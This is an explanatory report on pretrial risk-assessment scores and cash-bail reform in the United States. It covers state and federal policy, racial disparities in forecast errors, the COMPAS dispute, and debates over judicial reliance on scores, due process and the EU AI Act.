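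A New York law limited cash bail from 2020 but kept it for many serious charges. *Trump Targets Bail Reform in Latest Threat to New York's Federal Funding* (Gelardi, 2025) reports that the law has not increased crime or repeat offending. The pandemic disrupted courts and crime within months of the law taking effect, so statewide trends alone cannot isolate the law's effect. New York City judges had a release assessment throughout, though they often overrode it.

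### Illinois after cash bail

In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to end cash bail entirely, under its Pretrial Fairness Act. The law also made release rules more lenient by narrowing the list of charges for which a court can detain someone and raising the burden of proof for prosecutors.

Earlier Illinois evidence comes from Cook County, which includes Chicago. A 2017 order there required judges to set bail that defendants could afford. The order changed how defendants were released more than it changed how many were released. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County, a Loyola University Chicago study found that the share of released felony defendants who missed court rose from 17% to 20%, while the share accused of new crimes stayed at about 17%.

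*Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025), a Loyola study of the statewide law, reports that jail populations fell 14% in Cook and other urban counties and 25% in rural counties during the law's first year. By July 2025 the statewide jail population had risen considerably from its low point but was still below its earlier level.

The Daily Herald's *What's happened to crime rates, court-skipping since cash bail went away?* describes first-year findings from Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice that both crime and missed court dates had declined. The center cautioned that the drop in crime does not show the effect of the law ending cash bail, because crime might have fallen further without it. Every county came under the law on the same day, so no part of the state can serve as a comparison.

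Advocates and critics of the Pretrial Fairness Act report different outcomes in Cook County. Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) cites data showing that 94% of the more than 177,000 people released in the county have not been charged with a new offense against a person. Tabor and Kapoor (2026), in *Three things to know three years later*, written for the think tank Illinois Policy, report that new charges in the county have risen. Both can be true, because the 94% figure leaves out theft, drug and other charges and has no earlier rate to compare it with, and a count of new charges can rise simply because more people are on release.

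State data could settle part of this dispute. The law requires two state bodies to publish figures on jail populations, rearrests, electronic monitoring and court attendance. According to the Coalition to End Money Bond, the two bodies have not done so, and two nonprofits have sued to force publication.

Risk scores seem to play a supporting role in Illinois. A report by the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), whose volunteers watched detention hearings in Cook County in 2025, mentions a tool developed by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA. But the law's test for dangerousness is a "real and present threat" based on the facts of the case, which a score based on age and criminal history cannot establish. Prosecutors can also increase detention without any change in the law or the forecast. The Coalition says that the Cook County state's attorney automatically seeks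 detention for certain charges, regardless of the strength of the evidence.

### Federal and state policy since August 2025

President Trump's executive order *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, signed on August 25, 2025, gives the attorney general 30 days to send him a list of states and localities that have "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes that pose a clear threat to public safety. Agencies must then identify federal money that the government could withhold from those places. Tuquero (2025), in *Trump seeks to end cashless bail*, found no link between limits on cash bail and crime in the places that had adopted them. Goldin (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, called the research mixed.

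The order does not require the attorney general to make the list public. The proposed Cashless Bail Reporting Act would require the Justice Department to publish one within 30 days and update it every quarter, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Harris. The National Police Association (2026) endorsed the bill in July 2026, nearly a year after the order. It argued that most people with a recent violent felony arrest who are released without bail are arrested again within two years. That rate would support cash bail only if similar people who paid bail were arrested again less often.

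Texas has tightened its release rules, but a federal court has kept a more lenient one in place in Harris County. A 2021 law requires people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to leave jail, and a 2025 law limits who is eligible for low-cost or cashless bail. The day after Trump's order, Attorney General Ken Paxton asked a federal court to end the Harris County settlement, and four of the county's misdemeanor judges later joined his request. Paxton relied on the two state laws and on a 2023 appeals court ruling, in a similar Dallas County case, that federal courts should generally stay out of pending state prosecutions.

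Nguyen (2026) reports in *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* that U.S. District Judge Lee Rosenthal refused the requests on October 5, 2026, because they came too long after the appeals court's ruling. The decision therefore did not resolve whether the settlement conflicts with the newer state laws.

Elsewhere, the main reversals of 2026 were more about sentencing than bail. Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws in 45 states. It also highlights sentencing packages in Iowa, Kansas and Missouri that will increase prison populations, and governors' vetoes of reforms in Virginia and Colorado. Illinois's ban on cash bail was still in force in September 2026, three years after it took effect.

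## How forecast errors fall on different racial groups

Court-wide totals don't show which defendants the errors affect. A forecast can be equally accurate for Black and white defendants and still wrongly flag Black defendants as high risk more often. When the two groups have different base rates, this follows from arithmetic.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants from each of two groups. In group A, 30% would fail if released, and in group B, 50% would. In both groups, the score has a precision of 60% and misses 40% of the people who would fail.

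| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 200 |
| Would not fail | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not fail that the score wrongly flags. More people in Group B would fail, so the score flags more of its members, and if precision is equal across groups, more of those flags are wrong. Group B also has fewer people who would not fail, so its wrong flags are divided by a smaller number, which raises its false positive rate further.

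Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the same as precision. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share the score misses among people who would fail, so 1 − FNR is recall. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 17%, for group A and 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%, for group B.

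If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot have the same precision, the same miss rate and the same false positive rate in both. To lower group B's false positive rate to 17% without changing precision, a court would have to miss 74% of the people in group B who would fail. To reach 17% while keeping the miss rate at 40%, it would need the score's precision in group B to rise to about 78%, while precision in group A stayed at 60%. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best compromise in some cases, and notes that a court could achieve it by using a different cutoff for each group. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, calls race-specific models "a cure worse than the disease", partly because such models would probably violate constitutional equal protection.

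In this example, a small gain in accuracy reduces wrong flags in both groups but does not equalize their false positive rates. If precision rises to 61% in both, wrong flags fall from 120 to 115 in group A and from 200 to 192 in group B. Group B's false positive rate is still 2.3 times group A's, because that ratio depends only on the base rates when precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups.

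The false positive rate can also be misleading. Suppose police begin arresting 500 more people from group B, none of whom would fail or be flagged. The group's false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, but the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups.

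Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, because a score that is equally precise for two groups must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Among 6,150 Broward County defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

Longer records did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

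The two sides were answering different questions. One was how often high scores are right, which a judge needs to know when reading them. The other was how likely defendants who would have returned to court are to be jailed anyway, which is what those defendants care about.

Picard and colleagues found the same pattern in New York City. They built a score for research only, using nine facts about each defendant, and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in 2015 to predict any new arrest within two years. The AUC was similar across groups, at 0.72 for Black and white defendants and 0.74 for Hispanic defendants. But among people who were not arrested again, 23% of Black, 17% of Hispanic and 10% of white defendants had high-risk scores.

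### Arrests measure policing as well as offending

All of these comparisons treat an arrest or a charge as proof of an offense and the absence of one as proof of good behavior. Most crimes do not lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, arrest records will exaggerate or hide the difference in behavior between the groups.

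The direction of the error depends on the crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although police were more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for drug offenses.

For violent crime, the pattern can run the other way. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police arrested the offender in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and narrow for murder and rape.

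Much of this gap came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and police in each area arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with white offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. A forecast of "any new arrest" combines drug crimes, where arrests probably overstate Black offending, with assaults and robberies, where they may understate it.

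More data will not correct for unequal chances of arrest, because the model is both trained and tested on arrests. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, and police arrest 150 of them in the first neighborhood but 75 in the second. A model trained on arrests would rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, and its predictions would look accurate when the county checked them against later arrests.

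Adding an input to a model can worsen its forecasts while improving its measured accuracy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Suppose two men have identical criminal records, but one lives in a heavily patrolled neighborhood and the other in a quiet one. The man from the quiet neighborhood probably committed more crimes, since police there catch a smaller share of offenders. A model given their addresses should therefore lower its estimate of offending for the man from the patrolled neighborhood. If it is trained on arrests, it may raise the estimate instead, because patrols make his next arrest more likely. Its AUC for predicting arrests would then rise even though its ranking of who will commit crimes got worse.

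Researchers cannot observe undetected offenses, but they can test how much those offenses might affect measured error rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova asked what would happen to the COMPAS results if white defendants had really reoffended as often as Black defendants and police had missed the difference. Under most assumptions about who the undetected offenders were, the racial gaps in error rates grew rather than disappearing. COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants known to have reoffended. By the paper's formulas, the true figure in this scenario could range from about 37%, if all the undetected offenders had high scores, to about 60%, if they all had low scores.

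Missed court dates are less exposed to this problem because courts record them without help from the police. But the PSA's count depends on how the court responds to the absence, so a judge who excuses some defendants more readily than others can still distort the record.

### What happens to release

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated release decisions in New York using a forecast that ignored race, which is one definition of equal treatment. Black defendants were 48.8% of all defendants and 57.3% of those whom judges jailed. In the simulation, their share of the jail population rose slightly, to 59.8%, and the Hispanic share fell slightly.

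Kleinberg and colleagues then ranked people within each racial group separately and limited how many from each group the simulated court could jail. When the limits matched the judges' numbers, missed court dates fell by 24.6%, compared with 24.7% without group limits. When all groups had equal release rates, missed court dates fell by 23.0%. The gap between 24.7% and 23.0% is about 190 missed court dates per 100,000 cases, fewer than a one-point gain in precision would prevent in that court. A court that replaced logistic regression with decision trees could equalize release rates across groups and still prevent more missed court dates than before.

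Equal release rates do not produce equal false positive rates. A court would also have to use each defendant's race to enforce the limits, which is open to the legal objection that Picard and colleagues raise.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that New York City judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in risk, so the researchers estimated each group's average risk with the method Angelova and colleagues used in the mid-Atlantic city. By their most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of judges contributed to the gap.

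*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020) applies the same approach to forecasts. A machine-learning model that did not use race, set to release 73% of defendants, recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler regression modeled on a widely used pretrial tool had a similar gap. These gaps are only roughly comparable to the judges' gap of 4.2 points, but a county should not assume that replacing a judge's ranking with a formula's will narrow the racial gap. Both studies count new arrests as misconduct, so neither removes the effect of biased policing.

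The gap comes from the model's inputs. If Black defendants have more prior convictions than white defendants who pose the same risk, any score that adds points for convictions will rate them higher. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated this difference for each input and subtracted it before fitting the model. A conventional model had given Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than equally risky white defendants. The adjusted model removed that gap. It also cut the average squared error by 12.1%, because the researchers had also corrected for the missing outcomes of people in jail. A court that adopted the method could face a different legal challenge, since the adjustment uses race explicitly.

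How judges respond to recommendations also affects the racial gap in detention. In a RAND study, Anwar and colleagues found that racial disparities in detention shrank as judges followed release recommendations more often. The most compliant judges also released far more people, which can narrow the gap by itself. If a strict judge jails 80% of Black and 70% of white defendants and a lenient judge jails 40% and 35%, the gap is 10 points for the strict judge and 5 for the lenient one, although the ratio between the groups is the same.

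Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, studied 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. The state's risk tool recommended detention for 19% of Black and 7% of white defendants, while judges detained 59% of Black and 45% of white defendants. The researchers estimate that judges wrongly detained 51.4% of Black and 39.7% of white defendants. These estimates are weak evidence because the records did not include who missed court or reoffended, so the researchers used a statistical model to infer those outcomes from the tool's recommendations and the judges' decisions.

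The release rule can matter more than the score. Picard and colleagues simulated several rules for the 2015 New York defendants.

| Rule | Black defendants detained | Hispanic defendants detained | White defendants detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Detain the top two of five risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Detain only the top category | 22% | 16% | 10% |
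| Detain the top two categories, but only for violent felony or domestic violence charges | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Detaining only the top category jails fewer people from every group, but Black defendants are then 2.2 times as likely as white defendants to be in jail, compared with 1.4 times when judges decide. Adding the charge requirement nearly removes the gap and halves detention without improving the forecast. These results assume that judges follow the rule exactly, and the effect might not hold in a city with a different mix of charges.

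### Testing a score for each group

A county that uses the PSA has to check it on its own defendants. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, designed such a test for the PSA's new-arrest score, using more than 200,000 defendants from a mostly Black sample in Illinois and a mostly white one in Kentucky. The test checks whether the score puts a larger share of Black than white defendants in the higher categories, whether it predicts arrest in the same way for both groups, and whether its accuracy and error rates differ between them.

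A score can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Picard and colleagues' tool had a similar AUC for each group, but police rearrested 39% of Black defendants rated moderate risk and 26% of white defendants with the same rating. A judge who applied the average rearrest rate for that rating to everyone would underestimate the rate for Black defendants and overestimate it for white defendants.

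A new forecast can also make one group worse off without this showing in the average. In the earlier example, the court flags 300 people in group A and 500 in group B, with 60% precision in each. Suppose a new model adds employment records, which are complete for group A and patchy for group B.

| | Old precision | New precision | Change in wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 64% | 12 fewer |
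| Group B | 60% | 59.2% | 4 more |
| Both groups | 60% | 61% | 8 fewer |

The developer could truthfully report a one-point gain, even though all of it went to group A and four more people in group B would go to jail needlessly. A county can ask for results by group, but it may have too few cases to detect a change this small. With 500 flagged people, the margin of error on precision is about four points either way, five times group B's loss.

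## Arguments over letting forecasts guide or decide release

Using forecasts can help defendants on average and still cause some to be jailed needlessly, so measuring accuracy cannot settle how much power courts should give forecasts. Hardly anyone in the debate wants a formula to decide release on its own. People disagree about whether judges should follow forecasts more closely than they do now, treat them as one piece of advice, or stop using them.

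### The case for giving forecasts more weight

This argument starts from evidence that judges can be erratic. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) report in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the release rate of the most lenient fifth of New York City judges was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the strictest fifth. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Sentencing is a different task, but bail decisions made in a few minutes are unlikely to be more consistent.

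A formula always gives the same answer for the same record, and it usually predicts at least as well as an expert. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a review of 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and expert judgment. The rules were substantially better in 46% of them and about as good in 48%, while the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

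Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and 30 of them would miss court. A formula must make the same prediction for all 100, and it does best by predicting that all of them will appear, which is correct for 70. A judge who predicts that 30 of them will miss court, based on a hunch that carries no information, will be right about 58 defendants on average: 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70. The judge beats the formula only if more than half of the people picked out would have missed court.

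A judge can do that by knowing something the record leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started this line of research, gave the example of a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl said researchers should still check whether such exceptions improve predictions on average. Exceptions made by bail judges mostly have not. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm.

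Ludwig and Mullainathan add that a formula's mistakes are easier to fix than a judge's. Researchers can rerun a formula on old cases, find the error and change a weight, but they can't do the same with a judge's intuition.

Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that the tools courts have actually used have a disappointing record, which is the weak point of their argument. They blame poor design. Developers predict only part of what the judge cares about, ignore the fact that outcomes are missing for people held in jail, or don't consider how judges will react. No regulator requires trials of a risk score, as the Food and Drug Administration does for a drug. Their argument therefore supports using a well-built score, but a county still has to find out whether the one on offer is well built.

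Their example is the score they helped build, which New York City adopted in November 2019. The previous score recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants, and the new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%. Judges still released white defendants 3 percentage points more often. Better prediction probably explains only part of the change in recommendations, because the city also set new release thresholds and the old recommendations were much stricter than judges' actual decisions.

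Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) make a more modest case in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. Judges are legally required to consider flight and danger, so they will estimate both with or without a score, usually in minutes. Desmarais and colleagues argue that scores should be compared with those unaided estimates, not with perfection. This is a good argument against removing the score and changing nothing else. It is weaker where a legislature makes release automatic for certain charges, because nobody has to estimate risk in those cases.

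### Scores as advice

Desmarais and colleagues do not want scores to replace judges, and they favor a presumption of release. Most supporters of scores take a similar view. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, describe a score as a way to interrupt a judge's first impression. Experienced judges decide quickly and by habit, which saves time but lets stereotypes influence their decisions. A score that conflicts with the first impression gives the judge a reason to stop and think.

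In interviews, judges in three places that use the PSA described a tension between the statistics and their effort to learn about a defendant's life. They used criminal history and past violence to assess how blameworthy the defendant was. A score cannot correct that habit because it doesn't measure blame.

Another argument for advice is that it lets judges use facts that the formula lacks. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that an algorithm has a "longer" dataset, with many more cases, and a judge has a "wider" one, with more facts about each case. They regard it as an unsolved problem to teach judges when their extra facts should override the forecast.

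Supporters of advisory scores often promise benefits that only a binding score could deliver. The R Street Institute, for example, says that scores are not meant to replace a judge's discretion, but also that an objective assessment could cut missed court dates by 24.7%. That figure comes from the New York simulation, in which the judge never departs from the ranking. A county that lets judges reject the advice should expect a result closer to that of the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in missed court dates.

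Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, propose a middle course called the Handoff Tree. Each prediction comes with its own error rate, so the judge would see, for example, that most people with a given detention recommendation would not have failed. When the uncertainty is too high, the program gives no prediction and leaves the case to the judge. Violence flags are right about one time in nine, so a strict limit on errors would send nearly every possible detention for violence back to the judge, and the program would mainly speed up releases.

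### The case against using scores

Critics who want courts to stop using scores make several separate arguments, and the replies to them are not equally good.

In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson warn that models trained on data from before a court changed its bail practices can make "zombie predictions". Suppose a score based on years without reminders gives a group of defendants a 30% chance of missing court. If text message reminders now cut missed dates by 21%, the group's real risk is about 24%. A court that detains everyone above 25% would jail the whole group by mistake.

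New data would fix this if someone collects it after each reform. As with recalibration, the error matters less to a court that detains a fixed share of defendants, as long as their ranking by risk stays the same.

Koepke and Robinson also object that scores lend scientific authority to a vague idea of "dangerousness" and could make preventive detention more common. The interviews described earlier, in which judges cited scores selectively to justify harsh orders, support that worry. But Kentucky's recommendations against money bail seem to have made it easier for judges to defend lenient decisions. A score's authority can therefore encourage harshness or leniency, depending on what the local table recommends. That makes another of their complaints more important, that the public rarely examines the moral choices in those tables.

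An older objection is that a score judges a person by the average of a group. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to doctors who made the same point that if every patient is unique, past patients cannot guide treatment either. A judge who has "seen this type before" is also relying on a group, one that is small and imperfectly remembered. The objection therefore applies to any method of predicting behavior. It is a better reason to let each defendant show how he differs from the group than to discard the formula.

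Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest attack in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict what a person will do and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They list seven flaws, including poor proxies for the outcome that matters, limits on how well anyone can predict, and training data that do not match the setting where the system is used. They examined eight systems, including COMPAS, and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise. Jail needs an especially strong justification because it is a severe burden and the defendant cannot take the case to a different decision-maker.

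The PSA fits their description only partly, since it is a short table of points that a judge may ignore. But it does have one flaw they document. In some places that use it, violent rearrest is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the score, which leads courts to detain too many people.

Wang and colleagues judge a system by whether it delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, while Desmarais and colleagues compare it with the decisions of unaided judges. A score can fall short of those promises and still improve on unaided judges, so each side can accept much of the other's evidence without changing its mind. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm without fixing the flaws. The dispute then depends on what would replace the score. Someone who expects unaided judges and cash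 bail has a reason to keep it that someone who expects a rule of automatic release lacks.

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson shares many of the critics' concerns but opposes abandoning formulas. She argues that any prediction projects the past forward, so a judge's guess will carry the same racial inequality as a formula's, and replacing the formula with a judge would only make that inequality harder to see. She would rather courts respond to risk with support instead of restraint where they can. Where the data do not fairly represent serious crime, she thinks neither a formula nor a judge has a basis for predicting it.

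Other researchers disagree about whether better design could fix the tools. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Flawed* reports a statement in which critics said the technical problems "cannot be resolved", partly because relying on arrest and conviction histories leads the tools to label too many people of color as dangerous. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin replied that most tools do not rely on arrest records. That fairly describes the PSA's inputs, which count convictions, pending charges and missed hearings. But two of the three outcomes it predicts are new arrests, so unequal policing still affects its predictions.

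### Does a 1% gain matter because millions are affected?

The most common argument for small improvements is that they add up. Across 3.9 million release decisions, one more percentage point of precision would prevent about 9,700 failures a year, if judges followed the ranking and detention always prevented failure. Proponents add that refusing the gain would be careless because the software costs little to copy.

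The multiplication is correct, but it applies to harms as well. At the same scale, the example court's remaining errors become about 673,000 needless detentions a year. If a policy does more harm than good in one county, extending it to every similar county increases the net harm. The number of people affected is a reason to decide carefully, but it isn't evidence for any particular decision.

A shared model spreads one-time costs over more cases. If a model costs $1 million to build, that is $10 a case in a court with 100,000 cases and about 26 cents a case across the country. But a shared model also repeats its mistakes in every court that uses it, while a harsh judge's errors affect only one courtroom. Ludwig and Mullainathan count more than 66 million people in the places that use the PSA. However, a bad weight in a shared formula is easier to find than a judge's errors and can be corrected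 once for every court.

In the example court, using the better forecast means jailing 1,250 defendants who would otherwise be released and releasing 1,250 who would otherwise be jailed, so some people gain and others lose.

| | Newly jailed | Newly released |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Would fail if released | 500 | 250 |
| Would not fail if released | 750 | 1,000 |

On net, the change prevents 250 failures and 250 needless detentions. But it also jails 750 people who would have gone home under the old forecast and caused no trouble. Nationally, the change jails about 29,000 such people a year and spares 39,000 others from needless detention.

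Keeping the old forecast also harms people, because it needlessly jails 1,000 defendants whom the new one would release. A defendant who did not know which forecast would treat him better should prefer the new one, because it lowers his overall chance of being jailed needlessly. This argument is weaker if he can tell in advance that his group will be worse off under the new forecast, as group B was in the earlier example with patchy employment records.

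A court could avoid the problem by using the new forecast only to release people, freeing the 1,250 low-risk defendants and jailing nobody new. That would spare 1,000 people from needless detention and add 250 failures. At $15,000 per detention, the court would save $18.75 million, so the change pays off as long as a failure costs less than $75,000 on average. A county that distrusts its forecast could start this way, since the worst mistakes would be releases that the old rule would have refused, and the county could observe their outcomes.

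The 1% argument also depends on its baseline. A better ranking improves on today's decisions if judges follow it, but the gain may be small compared with that from a better release rule. In the earlier example, automatic release for low-level charges spared 6,300 people from needless detention but led to 2,700 more failures. A county can do both, so the comparison is only a reason to keep a better forecast from replacing the rule. Wang and colleagues worry about this kind of substitution because prediction lends itself more to jailing people than to rehabilitating them or helping them get to court.

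The earlier illustrative discounts for judges' responses and weak bail conditions would cut the national figure from 9,700 to about 1,000. Preventing about 1,000 failures a year can still justify a cheap software update, but not a large program or any new detention that the county could not defend on other grounds.

### What a defendant can contest

Due process requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty. A defendant might want to challenge the facts used to calculate his score, how the formula weighs them, or the conclusion the judge draws from it.

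The facts are the easiest to check and often worth checking. Suppose the missed hearing in the record of the 21-year-old accused of car theft was a clerk's mistake. Removing it would lower his failure-to-appear score from 4 to 3 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 4, which in some counties would change the recommendation. Mistakes can also make a person look safer than he is. Faddoul and colleagues note that data entry errors have led to wrong assessments, and cite a San Francisco man who was rated low-risk and committed a murder after his release.

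Secrecy is a stronger objection to some tools than to others. The PSA's weights are public, so anyone can add up the points, but the company behind COMPAS does not disclose its full method. Desmarais and colleagues say that courts must give each defendant his score and a chance to contest it, and that developers should publish how they chose and weighted the factors. Other parts of the process can remain secret even when the formula is published. Pilar Weiss of the Community Justice Exchange told The Intercept (2020) that risk assessment had become "totally political, manipulated, secret" in many places. A county could address part of that complaint by debating its release table in public.

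Judges' reasoning is hidden too. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the human brain "the ultimate black box", and a defendant cannot cross-examine a judge about a hunch. They accept, though, that "it's a complicated black box" is not an adequate answer to give someone in jail. They also warn that an explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything. In one experiment, people let a stranger cut in line for a copier about as readily when the stranger said "because I need to make copies" as when the stranger gave a real reason. A printout with the explanation "high risk because of criminal history" might reassure a judge in the same way.

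Wang and colleagues argue that proper review would use up the savings that make automated systems attractive. They point to the Netherlands, where a system for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against about 30,000 parents. The parents had little means of correcting the errors, and the government eventually resigned. For a short score like the PSA, review looks manageable. If a defense lawyer spent ten minutes checking the nine inputs for each of the example court's 25,000 detained defendants, that would take about 4,200 hours a year, or roughly two full-time lawyers. A model with hundreds of inputs would take far longer to check, and a court should weigh that extra time against whatever accuracy the added inputs provide.

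The best-known court ruling on these questions is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of taking part in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy because the method was secret, that using group data violated his right to an individualized sentence, and that the tool improperly considered his sex.

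The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required written warnings in future reports, including that the method is a trade secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to impose. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

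*Loomis* gives only limited support to pretrial scores. It binds only Wisconsin courts and concerned a man who had already been convicted. It also prohibited using a score to decide whether to lock someone up, which is close to what pretrial scores are for. Defendants who are still presumed innocent have at least as strong a claim to that protection, although courts may answer that pretrial detention, unlike a sentence, is supposed to depend on predictions.

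The timing of the defendant's chance to respond may matter more than secrecy or weights. In the Utah counties described earlier, judges rule from a file before any hearing, so the defendant cannot point out an error until the order is in force. In federal detention hearings, by contrast, the defendant has a lawyer and can call witnesses, and the government bears a heavy burden of proof.

### Where organizations stand

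In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk scores as a tool of reform, called for an end to all of them. It said the tools relied on information from an unequal system and made "really very weak guesses about the future" look scientific. It wanted courts instead to detain far fewer people, hold thorough hearings for those few, and help the rest get to court.

Desmarais and colleagues answered in an open letter that 19 other researchers, including Mayson, endorsed. They agreed with the institute's goals but, unlike the institute, thought the tools could help reach them.

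Civil-rights groups have mostly opposed risk scores. In a 2018 joint statement, more than 100 organizations said that courts should not use them, but listed conditions for places that did. For example, a score should never lead to a recommendation of detention, and any defendant not cleared for release by the score should get a full hearing with a lawyer. These conditions resemble using a forecast only to release defendants.

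Arnold Ventures, which paid for the PSA's development, still supports its use through Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, and presents the score as one part of a wider reform in which the judge makes the decision. R Street also supports scores as an aid to judges, but warns that judges override recommendations for release much more often than recommendations for detention. This was true in Utah, but in the mid-Atlantic city judges overrode recommendations for detention more often.

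The bail-bond industry opposes laws that replace cash bail, whether or not they use a risk score, because those laws would end much of its business. In August 2018, California passed Senate Bill 10, which abolished cash bail and required counties to use a validated risk score. Bail companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which stopped the law from taking effect. In November 2020, about 56% of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25.

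The bail industry opposed the measure because it wanted to keep cash bail. Liu and colleagues note that advocacy groups also opposed it because they feared that inaccurate and biased scores would do harm. Some of those groups disliked cash bail just as much, but voters could not reject the scores without keeping cash bail. We therefore cannot tell from the result whether Californians trust forecasts.

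The vote did not forbid counties to use risk scores either. By 2015, 42 of the 46 California counties with pretrial services already used one, according to a survey that Faddoul and colleagues cite. People who opposed both cash bail and risk scores were therefore left with both. A legislature that wants to end cash bail could avoid this outcome by voting on the release rule and the score separately.

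### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets limits that no American federal law imposes. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

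Pretrial scores are a borderline case under the ban. The defendant is already suspected of a particular act and a judge weighs the evidence, but the score predicts a future crime from his age and record. A court that detained people on the score alone would run the greatest risk of breaking the law. Forecasts of missed court dates probably fall outside the ban, because missing a hearing is not usually a crime.

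The Act allows other tools of this kind but classes them as high-risk. This category includes systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and systems that police or prosecutors use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Providers must test and document them, and users must be able to understand and override the output. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

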